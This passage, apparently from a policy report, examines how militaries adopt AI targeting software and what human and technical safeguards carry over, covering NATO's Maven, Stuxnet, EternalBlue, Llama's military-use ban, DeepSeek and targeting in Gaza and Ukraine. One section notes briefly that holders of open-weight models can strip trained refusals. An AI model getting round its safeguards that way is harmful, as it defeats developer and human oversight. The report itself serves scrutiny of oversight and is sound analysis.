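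The F-18 case also has a close equivalent, in which an analyst may click "approve" to mean that an object deserves a closer look, while the officer who receives the approval believes that someone has already confirmed the target. Bode notes that people will use these systems at several connected stages of a decision, which creates more opportunities for such misunderstandings. She also warns of action bias, a preference for acting over waiting. A force can reduce the misunderstandings by giving each approval a precise meaning and showing the user what will happen next. An adopting force needs to check both safeguards again after translating the software or connecting it to its own weapons.

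Moving a system can introduce new errors. If the buyer's drones and the supplier's maps use different reference points, every proposed target might be 100 metres off, and the analyst's screen would still look normal. Checking the system's coordinates against a known landmark at the start of each shift would reveal the error, just as checking the Iranian launcher's readings against a known airliner might have revealed its misalignment.

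Air-defence errors are also easier to discover than mistaken strikes on houses. The coalition knew at once that a Tornado was missing, and investigators recovered its wreckage and data recorder. To learn as much from a strike on the wrong house, a force would have to save what the analyst saw and investigate reports of civilian deaths, even when it had recorded the strike as going to plan.

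## How NATO took up the Maven targeting software

Air-defence systems have passed between armed forces for decades, and investigators have studied their worst failures. AI targeting software has a much shorter record. The best-documented transfer between allies is NATO's adoption of Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and command software. Officials have talked freely about how quickly NATO adopted it and how well it protects data, but have said little about how people check its recommendations.

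### From drone video to command software

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have computers pick out objects in drone video. Google, the first contractor, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. According to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension*, the Maven Smart System split off from that project in 2021 to combine databases that the US military had kept apart. A staff officer could then look up a friendly unit's supplies, an enemy's position or reports of local unrest in one place, instead of searching for hours or days. The image-recognition work continued separately at a US intelligence agency.

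US military use of Maven grew quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a five-year contract that would extend the software to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations. By September 2026, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

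This growth means an ally needs more rules. An ally that adopted only the 2017 image recognition would have needed a rule on who checks the labels. With Maven Smart System, it also needs rules on who may nominate a target, who chooses the weapon and who sees the estimate of civilian harm, because one program now handles all those steps.

### Fifteen months from contract to full operation

NATO went from a written requirement to a contract for Maven in six months, which it called one of the fastest purchases in its history. Its technology agency signed the contract on 25 March 2025 on behalf of Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. From the start, the stated purposes included targeting, planning and combining intelligence.

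Neither NATO nor Palantir disclosed the terms of their contract, according to DefenseScoop's *NATO inks deal with Palantir for Maven AI system*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it limits how NATO may use the software, or requires Palantir to show how accurate the software is. The price is also uncertain. Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026) gives €480 million, but that may be a mix-up with the Pentagon's own $480 million contract.

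The software then needed security accreditation, which is permission to run on classified networks. Accreditation can take 18 months on American networks. NATO gave initial approval after six months and full approval after a year, according to CSET's *Coalition Operations*, a September 2026 study of how such software could help allies fight together. Staff also used the software in several exercises, including Steadfast Deterrence, which ended in May 2026.

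The system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). Four days later, the technology agency confirmed in a letter to NATO's military headquarters that the software met all the command's requirements, which do not appear to be public.

The software now has more than 10,000 users. According to Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, it was available to everyone in Allied Command Operations at the end of November, and NATO planned to extend it to the rest of the organisation. 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*, a Ukrainian summary of a report in The Times, describes NATO using it to track Russian forces, analyse intelligence and plan operations. There are no public reports of NATO using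 it to carry out strikes.

### What accreditation and exercises can show

Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs NATO's Task Force Maven, said the accreditation gives NATO "full authorization to operate NATO MSS for everything, including exercises, missions, and activities". That is true of the system's permission to run on the network, but security accreditation deals with whether a system protects its information from intruders and leaks. CSET's *Outpaced* treats the American equivalent as a matter of cybersecurity compliance. A system could protect all its information and still misidentify a farmer's truck as a rocket launcher.

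Accreditation also cannot establish whether NATO uses the tool lawfully. No advance approval can, because lawful use depends on what commanders know about each target and what they decide to do.

Exercises are better evidence because people have to work with the software. However, the one function that NATO singled out from Steadfast Deterrence was automating "scripting and opposition forces responses", which means the software helped the organisers write the exercise's events and play the enemy. This saves them time but does not test whether the software finds real targets, or whether analysts notice when it is wrong.

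NATO says it tested the system extensively, so it may have measured both. It has good reason to keep detailed results secret, but it could say, without revealing any weakness, who ran the tests, whether the testers were independent of the team promoting the software, and whether the tests included planted errors.

Testing is also harder because users keep adding to the system. In a speech before full accreditation, David said that users had built nearly 50 applications on it and that online training would produce hundreds of builders by the end of 2026. *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026), published by AFCEA, an association for military communications, also reports that his team had integrated 15 existing systems in under a year.

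An application that formats a briefing can do little damage, but one that sorts proposed targets by how soon a weapon can reach them might put the easiest strikes first, even if analysts are least sure about those targets. It is not publicly known who tests such an application before a headquarters relies on it.

### Who chooses the AI models

NATO says the platform can run any AI model. It names models from the French company Mistral and the American company Meta, and plans to add others. David says NATO controls all software updates, which should let it refuse a new version that performs worse. But no public account explains which office approves a model, what tests it must pass, or whether a member state can object.

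The choice of model matters because test results for one model do not apply to another. Suppose two officers ask the system to summarise the same 50 reports about a warehouse, each using a different model. One summary mentions that families are sheltering there and the other leaves it out. If neither summary is labelled with its model, nobody can later work out which model tends to omit such details.

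In May 2026 Major General Paul Lynch, who directs NATO's intelligence policy, described a commander who receives contradictory reports from two members, each based on that country's own AI model. In Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel*, he said the alliance needs agreed standards for how countries train and document models, how they attribute the results, and what confidence level a model must reach before a commander can use its output. Each of the 32 members currently sets its own rules. Lynch was talking about satellite imagery and maps in general, but Maven was designed to combine this kind of material. NATO declared Maven fully capable in June 2026.

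### The principles and the board

NATO adopted its own six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, four years before it bought Maven. The table gives each principle in plain terms, with an example of evidence that would show NATO applying it to targeting software.

| Principle | In plain terms | Evidence that would show it at work in Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Members use AI in line with national and international law | A legal review of the targeting applications |
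| Responsibility and accountability | Identifiable people answer for what happens | A list of who must approve each step |
| Explainability and traceability | Users can understand an output and find out how it arose | Logs of the data, the model version and the reviewer |
| Reliability | The system works safely for defined tasks | Error rates for each model in different conditions |
| Governability | People can notice unintended behaviour and stop it | Trials in which operators have to catch bad output |
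| Bias mitigation | Developers and users try to reduce unwanted bias | Error rates compared across regions and types of target |

None of this evidence appears to be public for Maven. The principles are also too general to settle a particular case. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, calls them "real and serious" but points out that they are not thresholds. A headquarters could honestly claim to respect accountability whether its reviewers spend 30 minutes on each target or 30 seconds.

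In 2022 NATO created a Data and AI Review Board to help put the principles into practice. The board began work on a certification standard in February 2023 and expected to finish by the end of that year. Certification would be the obvious way to apply the principles to a product like Maven, but NATO mentioned neither the board nor a certificate when it announced full capability. The board may have reviewed the software in private. If it did not, the alliance's most prominent AI purchase bypassed the body NATO had set up to examine such projects.

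Members also disagree about what standard of human involvement to guarantee. In January 2026 NATO's science organisation published a study of "meaningful human control" over military AI, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026). The United States rejects that phrase, as Oktenli notes, and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of autonomous weapons. American guidance describes this standard as deliberately flexible.

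### National limits written into the data

The clearest evidence of a working constraint comes from the limits members place on the use of their own information. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's chief of AI, gives the example of a commercial satellite image that a member shares on condition that nobody uses it for targeting. Previously, everyone who handled the image had to know and obey the condition. Now the task force can tag the image "not for targeting", and the software keeps it out of the targeting screens. Lubecke said in AFCEA's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* that "you can't even make the mistake anymore".

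*Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that the system complies with two NATO standards. STANAG 4774 sets a common format for security labels, and STANAG 4778 describes how to bind a label to a piece of data. Lubecke says the binding is cryptographic, which should make it hard to remove the label undetected as the data moves between systems.

NATO has built the tracking of national restrictions into the software, where previously it depended on staff memory. This is an improvement, because CSET found that coalition staff had been recording the restrictions in "enormous spreadsheets", where a tired officer can easily miss a line.

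But the tag works only if the member adds it and every application enforces it. An officer who sees the image on another screen might still remember the location and enter the coordinates by hand. The tag also mainly protects the wishes of whoever supplied the image. An untagged image can lead to a mistaken strike on a family as easily as before.

Limits on the use of force are harder to put into a label. In Oktenli's example, one ally requires a person to authorise every attack, another allows autonomous attacks inside an approved area, and a third treats the same action as self-defence that needs no specific permission. It is unclear whose rule applies when one ally's sensors detect the target, another's weapon strikes it and a multinational headquarters has configured the network.

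Oktenli proposes that each state declare its limits in a form that software can read. The shared system would follow the strictest limit by default and record which one it used. For civilian harm, one ally might require a general to approve any strike expected to kill two or more civilians, while another might let a colonel approve strikes expected to kill up to five. A strike expected to kill three would then need a general's approval, whichever ally owned the aircraft.

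The drawback is that one cautious member could slow everyone's operations, perhaps during a Russian attack. Other members might then press that member to loosen its limit, or they might work around the shared system. Trying the rule in exercises first, as Oktenli recommends, would help members judge that risk. There is no public sign that Maven contains such a rule.

### People at the screen

NATO's targeting doctrine divides the process into phases with points where a commander decides, so adopting Maven did not remove the formal requirement for human approval. The amount of work that goes into that approval is unknown. David has said that his team is connecting "a multinational sensor-shooter kill chain", linking the systems that find targets to the weapons that hit them. He has not said whether NATO will add reviewers to keep up.

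Lubecke, a senior officer on the team introducing the software, has said that in future warfare machines must exchange data directly and that a human "can only get involved when they have to", while keeping some ability to change the outcome. He was explaining why data has to move quickly between machines, so it would be unfair to read this as a rule for approving strikes. But he describes a narrower human role than that of a commander who examines every target.

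Public evidence about training is also incomplete. An earlier CSET study, *AI for Military Decision Making*, recommended that people who use such systems in lethal operations pass an examination and hold a qualification for their role. The NATO training that David described publicly was for people who build applications. Analysts who check targets may also receive training, but officials have not said what it covers or whether analysts have to pass it.

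They have also said little about logging. Lubecke describes transparency and accountability as built into the platform, but doesn't say whether the platform records how reviewers handle each target. If NATO collects such records, someone outside the task force would also have to read them.

The task force had only eight people when Lubecke spoke, although it was about to double in size. Two American officers led it, so American habits, including those that have changed since the contract, can easily shape how NATO uses the tool. David told Forces News that his main obstacle was a "frozen middle" of officers who preferred PowerPoint, and he called their thinking dangerous. Some of them may just dislike new software, but mid-ranking staff are often the people who check targets, and a headquarters that treats all reluctance as backwardness could discourage useful doubts about a particular result.

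### Britain, the Netherlands, France and Poland

NATO members can also respond through their own laws and purchases. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, argues that Europeans expected American systems to follow the principles the allies had agreed. Under the second Trump administration, the United States has put more weight on speed and rejected many regulatory limits. Allies that relied on American restraint when buying these systems would now have to set more limits themselves.

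Britain published rules on military AI in November 2024, before NATO bought Maven. The defence ministry directive, JSP 936, requires the main parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers for responsible AI. It also requires project teams to assess ethical risks and to test systems throughout their service life. The directive binds the ministry as internal policy, so the ministry can change it without a vote in parliament.

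Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, call for mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI. Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, argues that secrecy, reliance on contractors and weak safeguards put human control in doubt. Critics are still asking for mandatory testing two years after JSP 936, which suggests that they find its requirements too weak or cannot see whether anyone follows them. People in Britain also worry about depending on the United States, but these criticisms are plainly about constraints.

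The Dutch debate is mostly about sovereignty. On 8 October 2026 three members of parliament proposed a motion asking the government for a timeline to develop an alternative to Palantir's products for the defence ministry within two years. Jagtenberg's *Motie van het lid Jagtenberg c.s. over een concrete tijdlijn* (2026) gives Dutch digital sovereignty and opportunities for Dutch business as its two reasons. It does not mention targeting or civilian harm, even though the Netherlands was still dealing with the bombing of Hawija.

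The government largely shares the aim. State secretary Derk Boswijk expects to have a European alternative to Palantir before the end of 2028, according to *Nederlandse leger vervangt over twee jaar Palantir* (Monterie, 2026). *Netherlands aims to replace Palantir with sovereign military AI system by 2028* (The Hague Insider, 2026) gives the target as mid-2028 and reports that the ministry has set no date for ending its relationship with the company.

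The Dutch politician Dassen asked in *Het FTM-artikel 'Palantir heeft 'gevaarlijke' grip op cruciale Europese infrastructuur'* (2026) whether the ministry had been running a trial of Maven for some time and, if so, why it had not told parliament. The question bears on safety constraints because parliament cannot ask about review steps or error rates for a tool it does not know about. The government postponed its answer on 17 November, according to 1848.nl's *Uitstel beantwoording vragen van het lid Dassen over het FTM-artikel* (2026).

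France is building its own AI-powered command system, Arcadia, which it tested during a NATO exercise in 2026. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French Army staff, described it as a response to Maven and asked whether France should "adopt Maven blindly". "Blindly" could refer to depending on an American supplier or to using software that France cannot inspect. A state that owns the code can examine it and set its own limits, which can make constraints easier to impose but does not guarantee that the state will impose them. No public evidence shows that Arcadia's users review targets more carefully than Maven's do.

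Germany's armed forces do not use Maven either, Seyfferth (2026) reports in *Palantir versichert Europa*, even though all NATO members have access to the alliance's version. Poland, by contrast, has signed a contract for the software, Adamowski (2026) reported on 30 November in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*, puts the contract's value at $300 million. Poland will have to decide how much of NATO's arrangement to copy, including the labels, and its own forces may be more ready than a NATO headquarters to use the tool for strikes.

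These debates have revived the fear of a hidden off switch. In October, after Ukraine accused Washington of slowing the Ukrainian military's satellite internet, Palantir executive Louis Mosley said that neither the company nor the US government could switch off NATO's Maven. Palantir has an obvious interest in saying so, but NATO does run the software on its own servers. If Mosley is right, the United States cannot disable the system, either in a crisis or to stop NATO from misusing it, so any restraint has to come from NATO and its members.

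CSET concludes that the main obstacles to using such software in coalitions are political or bureaucratic, including restrictions on sharing information, differing security standards and lack of trust in partners or in the technology. Newer obstacles are the backlash against American suppliers, made worse by the US government's treatment of Anthropic, and the search for "sovereign AI". Some of these obstacles are also safeguards for civilians. A member that withholds data until it knows how others will use it slows the coalition down, but it may be the only party able to insist on an answer.

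### Kept, adapted, on paper or dropped

National restrictions on data were adapted, and NATO appears to have tightened them. Officials have explained how the tag works and which standards it follows. The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from the people responsible for the system.

The requirement for human approval carried over to NATO at least on paper. NATO may also follow it in practice, but there is no public evidence either way. There is also no public evidence on whether NATO applies its six AI principles, which predate its use of the software, when it uses Maven.

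NATO kept security accreditation as a testing requirement and met it unusually fast. It is unknown whether NATO kept any requirement for accuracy. The certification standard would be the natural place for such a requirement, but there is no public sign that NATO has applied that standard to Maven.

The public knows least about the limits on civilian harm. NATO's doctrine includes no-strike lists, and Palantir's American product has a compulsory check against such a list. Officials have not said whether NATO's version runs that check, whose list it uses or how wide an area it searches. No public evidence shows that NATO dropped this or any other constraint, but the contract and the settings are secret, so outsiders would probably not know if it had.

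## Copied code and open-weight models

NATO has a contract with Palantir and a team of its own officers to introduce the software. An armed force that copies a tool or downloads it from a public website has no contract with the maker and gets no training from it. The maker may not know the force has the tool. Such a force gets only the constraints that come with the tool, and they last only if the force leaves them in place.

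Governments faced this problem with cyber weapons before they faced it with AI. Stuxnet's makers wrote its main limits into the code. EternalBlue was a general-purpose tool, and the limits on its use depended on the agency that owned it.

### Stuxnet: limits in the code

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Its makers, whom most experts believe to be the United States and Israel, aimed it at the centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It checked each computer it reached for one particular industrial set-up and attempted sabotage only if it found that set-up. Symantec, an American security company, also found limits on how the worm spread, such as a copy on a USB stick deleting itself after infecting three computers. According to F-Secure, a Finnish security company, the worm was set to stop spreading on 24 June 2012.

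Stuxnet still spread well beyond Iran. By 29 September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40% of them outside the country. The count included only machines that could contact the makers' servers, so the real total was probably higher. Langner (2013) explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that contractors who worked at Natanz carried the worm to their other clients on their laptops.

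The check on the target seems to have worked anyway. Most of the infected machines were ordinary home and office computers, and nobody has publicly reported sabotage outside Natanz. The extent of the damage at Natanz is uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, examined whether Stuxnet had destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, while Iran's president admitted only that it had affected a limited number.

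The makers needed these limits in the code because they could not recall the worm after releasing it. Langner found that the makers had no way to disable it on the industrial controllers it had infected. In August 2010 Iran also cut the connection through which they had monitored and updated it. The target check and the expiry date still worked after that, because neither required contact with the makers.

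But limits in the code restrain only unmodified copies. Anyone who studied Stuxnet could borrow its methods and leave out the limits. Langner estimates that well over half of its development cost went into hiding the attack. He doubts that imitators would put as much effort into concealment, worry as much about bystanders, or ask lawyers how to stay within international law.

Langner advises companies on protecting industrial equipment and wrote the analysis to persuade them to do more, so he had a reason to stress the danger. More than a decade later, nobody is publicly known to have reused the part of Stuxnet that attacked the centrifuges. That code was useful only against a plant like Natanz, so the narrow design that spared other computers also left less for others to copy. Langner argues, however, that the methods behind it could be used against other targets.

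### EternalBlue: limits in the agency

EternalBlue, a tool for entering computers through a flaw in Microsoft Windows, was useful against far more targets. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, had found the flaw and built the tool. According to Fortune (2017), a group called the Shadow Brokers obtained it and published it online.

In May 2017 the WannaCry attack used the tool to spread around the world. It locked hundreds of thousands of computers in more than 150 countries, including some in British hospitals, and demanded payment to unlock them, but paying did not help. The White House blamed North Korea. President Trump's homeland security adviser, Tom Bossert, told reporters that who suffered depended on the quality of the victims' defences, not the attacker's intent. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw two months before the attack, but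 many organisations had not installed it.

NotPetya followed a month later. The White House attributed it to the Russian military and called it "reckless and indiscriminate". It was part of Russia's campaign against Ukraine, and the security company ESET estimated that 80% of the damage was there, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Losses elsewhere were still very large. The Danish shipping company Maersk alone lost about $300 million, and the White House put the total damage in the billions. The Council on Foreign Relations (2018) links the spread to the leaked American tools. NotPetya could also spread between computers in other ways, so EternalBlue was responsible for only part of the harm.

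The NSA's rules for using EternalBlue are secret, but they must have depended on people and procedures inside the agency. To read a foreign ministry's email, for example, an intelligence officer would need approval, have to stay within one network, and have to stop if a supervisor ordered it. The Shadow Brokers published the tool without any of these controls.

The next users were free of the rules and also had less reason to be careful. The NSA could keep using the tool only while the flaw stayed secret, and a worldwide outbreak would have exposed it. North Korea and Russia had no secret to protect, because the tool was already public. They also had reason to hurry, because the tool stopped working on each computer that received Microsoft's repair.

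Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The comparison is too mild in one respect, because copied code, unlike a missile, can be used repeatedly and by any number of people. Task & Purpose, an American military news site, quotes a New York Times report that Chinese state hackers later used EternalBlue too.

### Llama and its ban on military use

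An open-weight AI model resembles EternalBlue more than Stuxnet, because it is a general tool that almost anyone can use. But its developer publishes it deliberately, usually with a licence. The licence for Llama, the model family from the American company Meta, prohibited military use.

In June 2024, six Chinese researchers from three institutions published a paper about ChatBIT, a military tool they had built on an early Llama model. Two of the institutions were under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). According to a Reuters report in The Japan Times (2024), ChatBIT was meant to process intelligence and provide reliable information for operational decisions. That would make it an AI decision-support system.

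The researchers trained the model further on 100,000 military dialogues, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*. Meta had trained the original on about two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). If each dialogue contained 500 tokens, the researchers added 50 million, or one for every 40,000 that Meta had used. They got nearly all of the model's language ability without paying for it. The small amount of military material is also a reason to doubt that ChatBIT had much military knowledge. The paper does not specify what the tool was for, so it is not evidence that Chinese troops used it.

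Meta replied that military use broke its terms, but it learned of ChatBIT only because the researchers had named Llama in a public paper. A force that didn't disclose its source would probably have escaped notice. Meta also had little leverage over the researchers. The supplier of a closed model can withhold the next version from a single user, but Meta would have had to stop publishing new models, which would have cut off every other user too. RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, describes enforcing Llama's military ban as a challenge.

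On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would let American defence and intelligence agencies and their contractors use Llama. It later extended this exception to several allied governments. Meta had probably been preparing the change for longer than three days, so the ChatBIT report may not have caused it. Meta still banned other militaries from using the model, but it could not enforce the ban abroad, so the PLA could use Llama as before.

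Some developers set no such limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that does not restrict what users do. An armed force can therefore use R1 without breaking any rule against military use. Meta does have rules on the use of Llama, and GZERO Media notes that open-source advocates have questioned whether Llama counts as open source for that reason.

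Besides restricting use through the licence, developers may train a published model to refuse some requests. Users who have the model's parameters can remove this safety training.

The developer also cannot correct mistakes in copies that others have already downloaded. Suppose Meta discovered that an old Llama model tended to invent a unit's position when two reports disagreed. Meta could fix the next version and publish a warning, but it could not fix the copies that armed forces already had, or find out whether those forces had read the warning.

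### What Chinese forces do with DeepSeek

By 2025 the PLA had less need for American models. TechCentral's *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025) presents Reuters' findings from a review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that can carry out combat-support operations by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Reuters also found about a dozen tenders that year in which PLA-linked organisations mentioned DeepSeek, according to Taiwan News.

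Some requests come closer to targeting. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a request for a DeepSeek-enabled system to command a group of uncrewed vehicles. Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul analysed thousands of public PLA procurement requests from a three-year period. According to The Decoder, they found that the PLA was testing AI for tracking ships and for finding targets on land, at sea and in space.

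A procurement request is evidence only of what a buyer wants. In November 2024 the PLA asked for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout in packs, but according to CTech, Reuters could not establish what came of that tender. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, find that PLA experts want to build DeepSeek into the whole chain from sensors to command, but that powerful institutions are divided, with some supporting this and others sceptical.

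DeepSeek may be helping the PLA use its models. The US State Department told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions, and Alibaba declined to comment on military use of its Qwen models, according to DroneXL (2025). If the State Department is right, the PLA may be getting training and updates from the developer. Another country's army that downloaded the same model would have to use it without that support.

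Meta's licence no longer matters much to the PLA. Chinese officials prefer domestic models, which DroneXL attributes to a search for "algorithmic sovereignty", or less dependence on Western technology. William Hannas of CSET doubted that anyone could have kept China out. He told Reuters, in a report carried by Profit, that the best Chinese and American AI scientists work together too much.

### How much the model matters

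Even if all this is true, it may make little difference to civilians, because a general language model is only a small part of a targeting system. The table shows what a force would need if it used a downloaded model to summarise reports about a suspected rocket launcher.

| Part of the system | Where the force gets it | The constraint that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that summarises reports | A public download | The licence and any trained refusals |
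| Model that recognises vehicles in video | Its own engineers or a contractor | Tests on local terrain and in local weather |
| Map of homes, schools and hospitals | Its own surveys and intelligence | The no-strike list and the estimate of civilian harm |
| Screen on which someone approves a target | Its own software team | The human check |

Whichever model the PLA uses, it has to create its own no-strike list and decide how many civilian deaths need a general's approval. Meta supplied neither constraint, so the builders of ChatBIT had neither to remove when they adapted Meta's model. NATO's version of Maven can also run Meta's models, so different militaries can use the same model under quite different rules.

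This objection is correct about most targeting restraints, but the history of EternalBlue makes it less comforting. Like a model in a targeting system, EternalBlue was only one part of the attacks that used it. It let WannaCry into computers, but North Korea decided what the attack would do once inside. A force that builds its own targeting system around a borrowed model is similarly free to include careful checks or leave them out.

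The model can also contribute more than the table suggests. According to the US official Steckler cites, adding Claude multiplied the number of targets processed each day by five. If a downloaded model brought a smaller force a similar increase, its analysts would have much more to check, and they would have no supplier that might tell them how other customers handled the extra work.

Open weights make testing easier. A force that holds the model can run it on its own reports as often as it likes, without showing them to a foreign company. The model also stays the same until the force changes it, so test results don't become outdated because a supplier sends an update. The sceptics whom Cheung and Lau describe might insist on such tests, since Chinese commanders, like any others, need reliable information. But that need gives the sceptics less reason to test whether the model's summaries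 leave out civilians.

### China's draft export controls

Governments could try to attach constraints before a developer publishes a model. On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of banned or restricted exports, according to the Chinese state media report *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026). *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (Yicai Global, 2026) describes the draft as part of the commerce ministry's routine management of technology trade, not a measure against any particular country.

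The draft treats open models leniently. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse. A licensing office could in principle serve that aim by asking developers to test a model for military misuse before they publish it, but a simplified procedure would give it less opportunity to do so.

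Customers could also continue to use Chinese models through an application programming interface (API), which the draft does not cover. An API lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. This form of supply gives the developer the most control, because the developer can see the requests and cut off a customer. An armed force that needs secrecy would have good reason to download a model instead.

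The strictest part of the draft would ban exports of the core technology of AI agents that serve national defence. China has a reason for this, since a rival could study such an agent for weaknesses. But if the PLA builds good checks into its military AI, many of those checks will probably be in these agents. Under the ban, a foreign army could download a capable Chinese model but not the safeguards that Chinese engineers had built for using one in war. China might still sell complete weapons with some of those safeguards inside, and the buyer could at least ask the supplier about them.

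## What armed forces learn by watching AI-assisted wars

An armed force can imitate a tool without any of its code by watching another force fight, reading the press briefings and building something similar. It mostly sees how many strikes the other force made and how fast, and seldom sees what people did between the software's proposal and the strike.

Two forces can look the same from abroad even if they review AI-proposed targets very differently. Suppose each strikes 200 targets a day with the help of AI. In the first, the software proposes 210 targets and reviewers reject 10. In the second, it proposes 600, and reviewers compare each one with fresh images and reject 400. Israel, Ukraine and the United States have all used such software in recent wars, and none of them is known to have published how many proposed targets its reviewers rejected.

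### Gaza: the Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military uses a system called the Gospel to propose buildings and other structures for attack. The military's former chief, General Aviv Kochavi, said in 2023 that it used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war the system produced 100 a day. Other armed forces learned about this pace from Kochavi, but only learned about the checks much later, from anonymous officers.

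In April 2024 two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published accounts from six intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023. The officers described a second system, Lavender, which rated people by how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack, mainly to check that the person was a man.

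At about 20 seconds per name, one officer working eight hours a day could approve all 37,000 names in about 26 days. At half an hour per name, a team of 20 working the same hours would need nearly four months.

According to the officers, the military had checked several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. If that sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were not militants. The military did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of wrongful deaths. But a 20-second check that the target was male would have caught few of these errors.

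Two of the officers said that in the first weeks of the war they could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. For a senior commander, the number was sometimes more than 100. Another program alerted them when a marked man entered his home, where his family was likely to be.

The Israeli military denied much of this. It said it used no AI system that identified militants or predicted whether someone was one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently, and that officers assessed the expected civilian harm for each strike.

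A recorded lecture from February 2023 complicates the first denial. In it, the head of AI at Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described using machine learning to find unknown militants by their resemblance to known ones. He also stressed that people made the decisions. Some speakers might call a program that scores people this way a database, while others might call it an AI system, so the dispute may be partly about words.

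The dispute about human review is harder to settle. The 20 seconds and the 10% error rate rest on the officers' testimony, and the military has released no logs to confirm or refute it. The evidence for the civilian limits is stronger. The New York Times, drawing partly on military documents, reported in December 2024 that an order issued on the first day of the war had let officers risk up to 20 civilians per strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had followed the law. In their long review of these systems, Nadibaidze and colleagues treat such reports as signs of a trend, not as a definitive description.

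### Ukraine: jamming and too few people

Ukraine's main shared map, Delta, combines drone video, satellite images and soldiers' reports. Another program, GIS Arta, assigns each target to a suitable gun, much as a ride-hailing app assigns a driver. Its users reportedly cut the time between finding a target and firing from about 20 minutes to one. Palantir also supplies software, and its chief executive, Alex Karp, claimed in 2023 that the company was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine.

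Ukrainian commanders decide whether to fire. Little is publicly known about how long they or their staff study a proposed strike, or how many civilian deaths they accept. They have a strong reason to be careful, since the civilians nearby are usually Ukrainian. But much of the fighting takes place where most residents have left, so a foreign officer who visits the front will see few decisions about strikes next to flats where people still live.

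In June 2022 the United States gave Ukraine HIMARS rocket launchers. That summer, anyone following the war could see depots explode, but not some important American checks on the launchers' use. About eight months after the delivery, The Washington Post reported that Ukraine relied on the Americans to supply or confirm the coordinates for most strikes with such rockets. The New York Times added in 2025 that American officers in Germany had reviewed the Ukrainians' target lists, and that the launcher crews needed an electronic key card, which the Americans could deactivate.

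A shortage of people is one of two pressures pushing Ukraine towards more automation. By late 2024 a Ukrainian archive had collected two million hours of drone video, which would take 1,000 analysts a year to watch once. Software that picks out vehicles lets a small staff use footage that nobody would otherwise see.

The other is jamming, which can cut the link between a drone and its pilot. Some units avoid it by connecting the two with a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control. Others fit a guidance module, which one Ukrainian company sells for $300, so that if the link fails, the drone continues towards the target its pilot has chosen. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20% to 70–80%.

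With the module, the pilot still picks the target, but nobody can call off the attack once the link is gone, even if a family car pulls up beside the target. Two forces could therefore both truthfully say that a human selects every target, even though only the one using the cable can stop the drone in its last seconds.

Ukraine's experts are less enthusiastic about automatic targeting than its reputation abroad might suggest. The commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in August 2025 that AI was used almost everywhere but could make mistakes. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that the technology finds "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. Steckler reports that every uncrewed system still needs at least one pilot, and the head of a Ukrainian drone autonomy company called the state of swarming "overstated".

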